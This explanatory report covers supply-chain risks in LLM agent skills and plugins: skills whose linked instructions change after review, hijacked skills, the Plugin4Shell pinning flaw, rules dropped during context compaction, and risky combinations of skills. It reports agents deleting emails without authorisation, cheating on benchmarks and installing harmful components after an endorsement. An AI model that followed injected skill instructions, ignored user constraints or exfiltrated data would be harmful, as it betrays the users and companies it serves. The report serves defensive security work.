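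That campaign's 1.7 million installations probably represent far fewer victims. Attackers can easily inflate the count, as researchers at Mitiga Labs did for a skill they published as a test, and a build server may reinstall the same skill for every job. Some users never run the skill they installed, some agents refuse the harmful step, and some machines hold nothing worth stealing. The count can also be too low, because a company that copies a skill into a shared repository may appear as a single installation even though every developer there receives it.

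In a June 2026 test described by Li and colleagues, researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents belonging to designers, marketers and their employers. They used a skill whose harmful content arrived only after review. The test shows that one skill can get into many workplaces, but it did not measure what a criminal would have gained.

Some companies may not know they have lost anything. The Mitiga skill copied a project's entire code to an outside server in four interactions with the user, and the audit log stayed empty. Stolen keys can also cause damage months later in a different system, where nobody would connect it to a skill. A company that finds a malicious skill on a machine should therefore replace every credential the agent could reach, even without any sign that someone has used them.

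## Inputs that change after they have been reviewed

The skill in Air Security's test contained nothing harmful when reviewers approved it. A review covers a component as it was on one day, but the agent acts on the content it receives weeks or months later, which can differ even if nobody at the company has changed a file.

Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". Hackaday (2025) describes a case involving Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. A maintainer would approve a proposed change, and a test server would then run it. The server compared dates to check that nobody had altered the change since the approval. Dates are easy to fake, so the server could run code that the maintainer had never seen. The project's main fix was to compare checksums of the code instead.

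An LLM agent has many more inputs that can change after they have been reviewed. The usual defence is pinning, or fixing an installed component to one reviewed version, but it covers only some of these inputs.

| What changes | When it changes | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that a skill refers to | Between review and use | No, because the skill's own files stay the same |
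| A skill or plugin, through a new version or a new owner | Between review and use | Yes, if the agent verifies what it downloads |
| The software libraries that a component needs | Between review and use | Only if the pin covers the libraries too |
| The vendor's system prompt | When the vendor releases an update | Only if the prompt is part of a version that the company can keep |
| Instructions the user gave earlier | During a session, when the harness summarises them | No |
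| The agent's memories | Between sessions | No |

### Between approval and use

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed Air Security's test from the company's report and the records remaining on GitHub. The skill offered to build a web page for a brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. It told the agent to follow the setup instructions in the tool's online documentation without involving the user. An honest author might write the same thing for a new tool that changes often. However, the documentation was on Air Security's site, not Google's, and the company replaced the page after the skill had passed review.

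Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner Air Security tried had marked the skill as safe. The company promoted it with an Instagram advertisement and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The new page was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

Hoppe could confirm some of this because the skill, the request to add it to a public collection and the review are all still on GitHub. Nobody outside Air Security has confirmed the 26,000 figure. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about it because the company is launching a skills marketplace, which it advertises at the end of the report. But the method doesn't depend on the number. On 23 September 2026, three months after the company publicly explained the trick, Hoppe found the skill still available in the collection.

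A reviewer could have caught this skill by checking who owned the address. That check would not always be enough, because a page that belongs to the right company can also change after the review. At the 12.5% rate in the survey that Li and colleagues cite, about three of the payments firm's 24 outside skills would refer to untrusted outside sources of instructions. The firm could search the skills for web addresses, copy the documentation it needs into its own repository, and have the agent read the copy.

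In the skills.sh campaign that Zenity Labs reported, the attackers changed the skills themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how they cloned existing skills under similar names and left the clones harmless at first. Once the clones had gained a solid number of installations, the attackers added instructions to steal credentials. A reviewer would have been right to approve an early version. The campaign's 1.7 million installations all belong to one family of skills and are not a count of users.

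Zenity also found hundreds of names that somebody had reserved on the registry without publishing anything under them, so reviewers have nothing to examine yet. Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity identified, but this did not delete the copies on users' machines. A company has to delete those copies itself, so it needs to know which skills it has installed and where.

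An attacker can also take over a skill that already has users. Air Security reports that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. Both numbers come from Air Security, which has the same commercial interest here as in its earlier test. If they are roughly right, a publisher's good reputation at installation is weak evidence about later versions, because a different person may be writing them.

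### Pinning, and one missing check

Pinning should prevent both of these attacks. Marketplaces for agent plugins pin each plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. After someone reviews that snapshot, every agent should install only that snapshot.

In September 2026 Air Security published a flaw in this arrangement and named it Plugin4Shell. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot, but none of them checked that the files they received matched it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the fetched code with the pin and stops if they differ.

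The attack required no action from the victim. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the same unverified step. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the substituted code could reach machines where the plugin was already installed. Reviewing the plugin and relying on the pin did not protect a company from this attack.

| Agent | Vendor's response as of 21 September 2026 |
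|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product; it advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity |

The risk also depends on where a plugin's code is stored. According to Air Security, GitHub's servers block the form of the attack that works against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, but Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow it. For now, a company that still uses Copilot could use only plugins stored on GitHub. Marketplaces cannot fix the problem for their customers because the missing check has to run inside the agent.

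Air Security slightly overstates its evidence when it claims to have proven the whole chain "end to end", from taking over a skill to defeating the pin. The company had working attacks against all four agents, but it studied takeovers separately, and its 26,000-agent test did not require defeating a pin because only the web page had changed. Help Net Security does not mention any criminal use of Plugin4Shell.

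A correct pin can also cover too little, because a program's libraries have their own versions. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports an example that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found in the company's lab. An administrator had pinned an MCP server to one exact release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of libraries. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the ones for encryption and login tokens, while the server's own version number stayed the same.

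The cause was the launcher, the small program that downloads and starts the server. The server's developers had published a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library, but the launcher ignored it and fetched current versions whenever it rebuilt the installation. An attacker who hijacks a popular library may control it for only minutes or hours before somebody notices. A single server that fetches new libraries every few days might not do so during that time, but a company running many such servers on many machines is more likely to install the hijacked version.

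The consequences could be serious on a machine like the one in Corelight's lab. In one week, its MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and any code that got into their libraries would have had the same access. The lab's setup was not unusual. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and 23 of them, if installed as recommended, would fetch libraries from a public registry at every launch, installation or rebuild. Lagermann adds that every administrator he has spoken to was using at least one such server, but he does not say how many administrators he spoke to.

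### Changes in the vendor's own layer

Customers do not review changes to the system prompt before they take effect. Anthropic's large cut to Claude Code's system prompt may well have been an improvement, but a company that had tested its own instructions with the old prompt would have had to retest them to know whether they worked as before.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an instruction it had added to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten replies had made the agent's coding worse. The company withdrew the instruction within days. Until then, customers could notice that the agent's work had deteriorated, but they had no simple way to tell whether the cause was a change to the product, a harder task or a fault in their own instruction files.

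The effects were much easier to see at xAI, because its chatbot Grok replies in public. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and began publishing the prompts on GitHub. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI attributed to an update that was active for 16 hours and was separate from the language model. Outsiders can compare versions of the published prompts, but a customer would have to check at the right moment, and the prompts do not cover every piece of software that adds text to the input.

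A company can detect some of these changes by testing. The payments firm could keep about 20 typical tasks with known correct results, including a few where the agent should refuse or ask for approval. It could run them each week and after every new version of the agent, and record the version with the results. A sudden drop in correct results with no change in the firm's own files would suggest that the vendor had changed something. Results vary from run to run, so a set this small would catch a large change in behaviour but probably not a slight one.

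### Rules that a summary drops

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how a harness can lose or alter text while an agent works. When harnesses compacted long conversations, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. When agents stored claims in memory, the limits on how those claims could be used went missing in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The original papers support both figures, but failure rates in practice are probably lower.

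The 17% comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which stud, which studies instructions that limit how an agent does a task without being part of its goal, such as a request not to delete any emails until the user confirms. In the first experiment, an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, under an instruction not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

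The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Across all 100 sessions, it dropped the instruction in 75 and kept it in 25, so the agent deleted emails in about 37% of the sessions where the instruction was dropped and 8% of those where it was kept. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. Repeating a rule therefore helps, but an agent may still delete emails if its summary describes that as the job.

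Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different constraints in the first user message of conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and checked whether each summary still contained them. The 17% figure comes from this test. Two of the methods do not use a language model to write the summary, and these kept none of the constraints. Most of the others used fairly small open models. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the prompt and the type of conversation.

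The test's chat conversations were also unusual, because the researchers made each one long enough by joining about 128 unrelated conversations on average. A summary could reasonably omit an instruction from the first of them. This does not fully explain the losses, because the researchers also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues in coding sessions they had not joined together, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

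Stronger models do better but still lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran several leading models of early 2026 on jobs that took hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule can't be recovered.

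On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. The agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so the experiment does not show that a lost rule caused any cheating.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated, or about 75% when a different model judged the results. That is far better than 17%, but the losses were uneven.

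| Type of instruction in real sessions | Share dropped at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Suppose a developer at the payments firm types "don't touch the settlement module" at the start of a long session. If every compaction carried the same 36.8% risk of losing the instruction, it would have only about a one in four chance of surviving three of them. Even if the instruction were lost, the finished feature could still pass all its tests. In the experiments, the timing of compaction did not measurably affect the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, because the agents could reread their work on disk. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) similarly found that progress stored in files depends less on the summary than progress that exists only in the context. The developer typed the instruction into the conversation,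 so there is no copy on disk for the agent to reread.

A model can become less likely to obey a prohibition as a conversation gets longer, even when the prohibition's text stays in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* tested 12 models in 4,416 trials and found that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with rules that required something stayed at 100%. The paper's explanation is that the model sees the required item in its earlier replies and includes it again, but nothing in those replies shows that it obeyed a prohibition. Prohibitions held up well in Mittal's experiment, but that experiment added a second task instead of more turns, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

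The easiest remedy is to put lasting rules in an instruction file. Claude Code rereads CLAUDE.md when it compacts a conversation, so a rule in that file is restored word for word. Vendors could also handle constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built a step that extracts the user's constraints and appends them to the summary, and it kept over 90% of them in all three of their controlled settings. The step requires an extra model call, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker could target it with prompt injection if it reads untrusted text. For the settlement module, a built-in control that blocks changes to the folder would not depend on the summary.

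### Memories that lose their source

A claim can lose its source when an agent stores it in memory. Suppose a customer writes "Refunds under £500 need no approval" in a support ticket. If the agent stores only that sentence, it cannot tell in a later session whether the claim came from the compliance officer or from a customer who wanted a refund. Accurate memories can also cause trouble. For example, a calendar can correctly show that an employee is free on Tuesday, but that doesn't mean the employee has agreed to a meeting.

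In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, the source of the 48 in 49 figure, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, and in the other, the same claim came only from a source that could not authorise its use, such as an outside document. Seven models then wrote memories from these conversations, following seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems.

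A combination counts towards the 48 if it failed in at least one of 350 cases. On average, the stored memory gave a claim more authority than its source justified in 17.8% of cases. That average is low partly because the agents left the claim out of memory in 74.0% of cases. They stored it with its limits intact in only 8.2%, so more than two thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored had lost their limits. The one combination without a failure stored none of these claims.

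The researchers also tested how agents act on such memories. When a memory gave no source, seven models carried out the related action in 50.3% of the cases where they should not have and 49.4% of the cases where they should have, so they were in effect unable to distinguish the two. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory lowered the rate of wrong actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory may authorise lowered it to 5.8%.

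In a complete system where one model assigned the labels automatically, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one system on one benchmark, with a simple policy that treated everything from a tool as unable to authorise an action. A real company would have to decide what to trust each of its tools for. Zhan and colleagues tested no Claude models, so their rates do not show how often Claude Code's automatic memory has this problem.

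Memories can also become outdated, as instruction files can. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which facts that agents had stored were later reversed. After that, agents that only added memories did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. Developers at the payments firm could read their agents' notes from time to time and delete any that are wrong or have no clear source.

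Some agents also turn their own successful work into new skills. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a skill can include a step that was right for the original tasks but leave out the conditions that made it right. If the agent saves a skill in the repository, the team should review it as they would a colleague's code.

### The cost of freezing everything

Freezing components works. Corelight froze five MCP servers by pinning each to one version, installing it once from its lock file and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their libraries matched the original list every time.

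But frozen software also misses fixes. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that were important for security. Plugin4Shell is a clearer example, because the fix for the pinning flaw arrived as an update to the agent. A company that had frozen Claude Code at a version before 2.1.179 to avoid unreviewed changes would have kept the flaw.

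How fast to update should therefore depend on the component. The agent itself and the libraries that handle encryption or logins need security fixes within days. A text-only skill rarely needs an urgent fix, so the payments firm loses little by keeping its copied skills at the version it has read and having someone read the changes before accepting a new one. The firm still has to check occasionally that the text is correct, because a skill kept at one version goes out of date.

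For libraries, the firm could wait a day or two before accepting an ordinary release, since others often discover a hijacked version within hours. It could skip the wait when a release fixes a known security flaw, but someone has to read the security notices for this to work. Lagermann runs a nightly vulnerability check on his own servers and updates them the next morning if it finds a problem. He advises users of other people's servers to follow the maintainers' update recommendations.

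The firm can freeze the open-source database server and the one its platform team built, but not the ticketing server, because the supplier runs it and can change its tools and their descriptions at any time. For that server, the firm can only restrict what the agent may do through the connection, for instance by letting it read tickets and add comments but not close tickets or change a customer's details.

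## Harm from combinations of acceptable skills

The payments firm could read and freeze all 40 of its skills and still fail to foresee what two of them do together. Suppose one skill looks up customer records so staff can answer questions about refunds, and another publishes reports to an outside website for the shops that use the firm's service. A developer asks the agent to publish a summary of last month's disputed refunds. The agent collects the disputes with the first skill and publishes them with the second, and the report includes customers' names and account numbers.

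Compositional risk is the risk that skills that are each acceptable alone together let an agent do something harmful that no single one allows. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve a skill that reads internal records because the records stay inside the firm, and a second skill because it publishes only what the agent gives it. An agent with both skills could publish the records. Unlike skills that displace one another, both would be working as intended.

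*CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for company agents, divides the data that an agent retrieves into entries the task needs and entries the recipient should not see. In the example, the task needs the number and value of the disputes, but the agent leaks data if it also passes on the names.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, give a formal version of the argument. It has four steps:

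1. A skill gives the agent a set of capabilities, such as reading a record or publishing a page.
2. With one skill, the agent can use these capabilities singly or one after another, in any order. The set of all such sequences is the skill's capability space, G.
3. With skills A and B in the same session, the agent can also build sequences that mix capabilities from both.
4. Every sequence that was possible with one skill is still possible with two, so the joint space contains both separate spaces.

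If every sequence in the joint space is safe, each skill must therefore be safe alone. The reverse does not follow, because the joint space usually contains sequences that neither skill had. Zhou and colleagues define this additional part as

E = G(A ⊕ B) ∖ (G(A) ∪ G(B))

A ⊕ B means the two skills together, ∪ joins two sets, and ∖ removes one set from another. E is therefore everything the agent can do with both skills together but not with either one alone. If both skills are safe alone, the combination is unsafe exactly when E contains an unsafe sequence, and a reviewer who examines each skill separately never looks at E.

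If the firm's two skills have one capability each, E contains two sequences: read then publish, and publish then read. Only the first is a problem. E grows quickly as the skills gain capabilities. If each skill has three, all different, each allows 15 sequences on its own and the two together allow 1,956. E contains the 1,926 that need both skills. Nearly all of these would be harmless or pointless.

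The argument is valid, but it applies to any tools that somebody can use together. An employee who can open customer records and send email has the same two capabilities. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved a similar result for AI agents several months earlier and acknowledged that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem shows that a harmful sequence can exist, but not how many real pairs of skills have one or how often an agent would carry it out.

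The second step also assumes that the agent's capabilities come only from skills. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell can read files and send them over the network without any skill, so a new pair of skills may add no new capability. The argument matters most when a skill gives the agent access it otherwise lacks, such as a login to the publishing site.

Agents differ from older software in how data passes between components. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare skills with Android apps, of which researchers have checked 13 million pairs for risky communication. Android passes data between apps according to declared rules. In an agent, the model decides while it works whether to carry one skill's output into another, so there may be no line of code connecting them for a reviewer to find.

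### How common risky pairs are

Wang and colleagues built SkillReact, a measurement tool, and used it on 1,520 skills from ClawHub. It searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, then checks them against ten forbidden combinations. For example, it treats reading files combined with sending data over the network as possible data theft. The tool flagged 869 skills individually. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of these (22.25%) matched a forbidden combination when the tool combined the two skills' capabilities.

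Most of these matches were false alarms. The search matches ordinary prose as well as code, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill handles credentials. One person audited 200 matches and judged 39 to be real risks. After weighting for how common each forbidden combination was, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3–27.4%), or very roughly 4% of all pairs. The auditor saw two language models' verdicts before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

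Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on a risky pair of skills. They installed skills that together covered downloading a script and running it, then asked three Claude models to do both. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

The skills do not seem to have caused this. In a further test, six models from other vendors agreed to the same request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. SkillReact is therefore good evidence that risky combinations are common among published skills, but not that they make a model more willing to do harm. The test also used an openly suspicious request, so it is weak evidence about accidents like the refund report, where nobody asks for the harmful step.

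### What passes from one skill to the next

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, which tests what agents do when the output of one skill can affect the use of another. The benchmark defines the risk of a sequence of skills as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability of harm if it does. A harmless first skill can raise either probability, and the benchmark covers three ways this can happen.

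In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a device or a permission setting, and another changes it. A trial counts as harmful only if the second skill changes the target that the first one found. In trust transfer, a review skill endorses something harmful and the agent then decides whether to install it. In authorisation confusion, the agent reads advice that stops short of approval and then has to approve or refuse a risky request.

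| Model | Capability flow, both skills | Harmful installation after an endorsement | Risky approvals, unrelated context | Risky approvals, after strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 2.9% | 17.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | Not tested | 10.5% | 17.4% |
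| GLM-5 | 26.4% | Not tested | 20.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 26.9% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Not tested | Not tested | 47.3% | 88.4% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that capability flow caused harm in 33.6% of trials on average with both skills, but in almost none with only one. This contrast is largely a result of the test's design, because a trial counts as harmful only if the agent both finds a target and changes it. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.5 caused harm about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4, so a company that switches to a newer model could change its risk without changing any skills.

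The trust transfer result is harder to dismiss, because the endorsement raised the average rate at which the five models made the harmful installation from 1.1% of trials to 83.9%. Opus 4.5 made the installation every time after an endorsement, although it caused harm in at most 1.2% of trials under any condition of the capability flow test, so a model that resists one mechanism may not resist the other.

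The containment argument also does not fully cover trust transfer. The agent could already install the harmful component, and the endorsement only made it more likely to do so. Listing what each skill can do would not reveal this effect. At the payments firm, a skill that checks software libraries might report "no known problems" for a library, and the agent might take that as permission to install it.

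In the authorisation test, risky approvals rose from 15.7% with unrelated context to 27.0% when the agent had ordinary information about the request, and to 34.0% with strong advice from another skill. More than half of the rise therefore occurred without a second skill. All three tests used simulated environments, so the rates do not show how often a company's agent would cause such harm.

### What happens without an attacker

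Zhou and colleagues assumed an adversary who chooses both the skills and the task. In that setting, they found that skills that had passed review separately could produce harmful behaviour together, more often when the request pointed towards that behaviour. Their finding does not show how often accidents happen in a company, because its developers choose skills for their work and make ordinary requests.

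*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which found that agents can leak data even when there is no attacker. The institutes tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund, and none of the agents completed every task correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but read data they did not need or sent information to the wrong people. About half of the tasks required more than one MCP server, but some of the failures could have happened with a single tool, so the exercise does not show how many came from combinations.

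*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of combining information. In one example, an employee asks an agent to prepare a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching calendar entry, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about non-compete clauses. No single source reveals that the employee may be looking for another job, but the agent infers it from the four together and mentions it in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

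Across 1,000 artificial cases of this kind, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Adding a warning to the prompt helped only slightly. Qiao and colleagues designed every case so that the data needed for the task also contained clues to the sensitive conclusion, and they say the benchmark does not estimate how often this happens in real use. The results still show that a harmless request can lead to a harmful combination, and that an agent may not notice.

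The payments firm should be especially careful with its ticketing system. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that excessive disclosure by agents was most common in tickets, and more common in handoffs and comments than in the main business records. A colleague who takes over a ticket may need only its status and the next step, but an agent can easily paste in the customer's whole history.

### Reviewing pairs or limiting data flows

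The firm's 40 skills make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880 groups of three. At ten minutes per review, the pairs would take 130 hours and the groups of three about 1,650 hours, or 41 working weeks. Adding one skill creates 40 more pairs and 780 more groups of three, and every update to an existing skill means reviewing 39 pairs again.

Checking only pairs of skills would miss some risks. One of SkillReact's forbidden combinations requires network access, permission to write files and the ability to run programs, and three different skills could each supply one of these. If the 4% estimate applied to the firm, about 31 of its 780 pairs would be risky, but the automatic search would flag about 174.

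Wang and colleagues propose a faster check that adds up the capabilities of all the installed skills whenever somebody installs another. It takes less than a millisecond, but its quick mode warns only about forbidden combinations of capabilities that the new skill creates. In their sample, 70.5% of skills could send data over the network and 45.6% could read files. A set of 40 skills would almost certainly have both capabilities already, so the quick mode would not warn about data theft when the firm added another skill. The quick mode would be more useful for an agent with few skills.

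The firm could instead look for places where data can move between skills. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a link between two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and supply it to the second in a suitable form. For 1,062 popular skills, matching by general risk labels produced 829,462 links, while this method produced 13 suspicious chains. All 13 chains worked in tests with an outside attacker.

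That list is a good place to start, but it cannot be complete. When Li and colleagues tested a random sample of the 829,462 links, 16.5% of the attempts also succeeded. Even if only 1% of the links were dangerous, that would be over 8,000 links.

A firm can limit data flows without listing dangerous skills. If it has five stores of sensitive data and an agent can send data out in six ways, the firm has 30 routes to decide on, however many skills use them. A new skill adds decisions only if it brings a new source or destination. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends applying least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access a job needs, to whole workflows and to the conclusions an agent draws.

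Information-flow control is one way to enforce such decisions. The system labels data by sensitivity and trustworthiness, and blocks tool calls that break the policy for those labels (*SPA*, 2026). Once the agent has read a customer record, the harness could treat everything in the session as confidential and block the agent from publishing any of it. The refund report would then stay inside the firm whichever skills the agent had used.

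Labelling the whole session also blocks harmless reports, including one that contains only totals. More precise tracking is difficult because a model can reword data, and data can influence a model's decision without being copied (Cai and Wen, 2026, *Ghost in the Agent*). *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a checker that decides whether each item may go to a given recipient, and reports very low leakage in its tests, but data would still leak if the checker wrongly approved a transfer.

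Somebody also has to write correct policies for the tools, though *APPA* (2026) describes a system that accepts unlabelled tools, so a company need not label every tool before it starts. Permissions and isolated sessions can limit the same routes more simply. For the refund report, the firm could have its database produce a fixed table of totals and let the publishing skill send only that table.

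The harness should require approval from a named person before any installation or refund, regardless of what another skill has reported. Limits on confidential data would not be enough, because the agent could still treat advice as approval.

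## What scanning before installation can establish

The person who approves installations at the payments firm needs evidence about each skill. A skill scanner is a program that examines a skill, usually before installation, and gives a warning if it finds signs of harm.

### Four ways to examine a skill

| Method | What the scanner does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Searches the files for known malware, suspicious commands, exposed passwords and similar signs | Cannot tell whether a suspicious command is part of the skill's job |
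| Data tracing | Follows data through the skill, for example from a private file to an outside server | Can miss data whose source or destination is settled only when the skill runs |
| Language model as judge | Reads the skill and assesses whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose | Results depend heavily on the model |
| Sandbox execution | Has an agent use the skill on an isolated machine, and records the files, programs and network connections involved | Records only what the agent does in that run |

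Many scanners combine several methods. *SkillSentry* (2026), for example, uses suspicious findings in the files to decide what to test in a sandbox, because the files alone do not show whether a harmful step would ever run.

Pattern rules have trouble detecting harm that is split between a skill's instructions and a script. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a presentation skill with the same kind of "backup" upload as in *Skill-Inject*. The instruction to make a backup and the script that uploads a file each look normal, so a reviewer who reads only one of them may see nothing wrong.

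Their own scanner, SCS, traces the data across both parts:

1. A language model translates each relevant instruction into a simple program statement, such as "read this file" or "run this script".
2. SCS connects these statements to the code in the skill's scripts, so that a file named in the instructions is linked to the script that receives it.
3. It labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and what the skill can do with it, and carries the labels along the links.
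4. Fixed rules raise an alarm for dangerous chains, such as a sensitive file reaching an unknown server.

SCS consistently flagged the presentation skill with all five language models the researchers tried. Two rule-based scanners classified it as harmless. Three scanners that use a language model to assess skills, including Cisco's, either missed it or gave results that varied with the model used. NVIDIA's and Tencent's scanners detected it, but their reports included some wrong or irrelevant evidence.

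### Who runs the scanners

ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc attackers published their skills, now scans every new version before listing it. According to OpenClaw, the check uses ClawHub's own pattern rules, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. VirusTotal passes files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, while SkillSpector combines rules with a language model. Another model then uses the three results and the skill's origin and moderation history to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. None of the three scanners fully captures what a skill does when it runs.

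The skills.sh registry shows results from three outside scanners. In the registry results reported in *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), agent-trust-hub had flagged 13.8% of the skills it scanned, Snyk 7.7% and Socket 3.8%.

A registry's checks don't cover skills that arrive by another route, such as the 18 the payments firm copied into its repository. The firm would have to scan those itself. Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent publish scanners it could use.

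### How accurate they are

A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and on 299 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 7.2% | 4.4% |
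| Cisco, with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% |

SkillLite is the researchers' own scanner, built for compact models that a company can run on its own computers. Fixed rules first collect suspicious passages from all the files. The model then infers the skill's purpose and judges whether the passages fit it. On a different test set, SkillLite missed 4% of malicious skills when it included the step of inferring the purpose and 71% when it did not.

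The other scanners in the table also ran with small models where they needed one, and a stronger model can change the results greatly. SkillSpector caught 21% of the malicious skills in this test, but between 79% and 99% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, depending on which of five larger models it used. Both sets of malicious skills draw on those that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, so the choice of model probably explains much of the gap. SkillSpector had its highest detection rate with GPT-5.4, but it also flagged about 61% of the harmless skills with that model.

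Detection rates also depend on the scanner's settings. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 91% of malicious skills, compared with 7% in the table. Truong-Le and colleagues had used a separate set of skills to choose how many alerts counted as an alarm, and with that setting the scanner also flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills. The malicious skills also differed from those used for the table. A company that reads "91% detection" in a product description should therefore ask for the false alarm rate, the model, the settings and the test set.

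SCS, which traces data across instructions and code, caught 95.2% of 117 malicious skills on average. Its false alarm rate works out at about 24% of 117 harmless skills, so this tracing does not eliminate false alarms.

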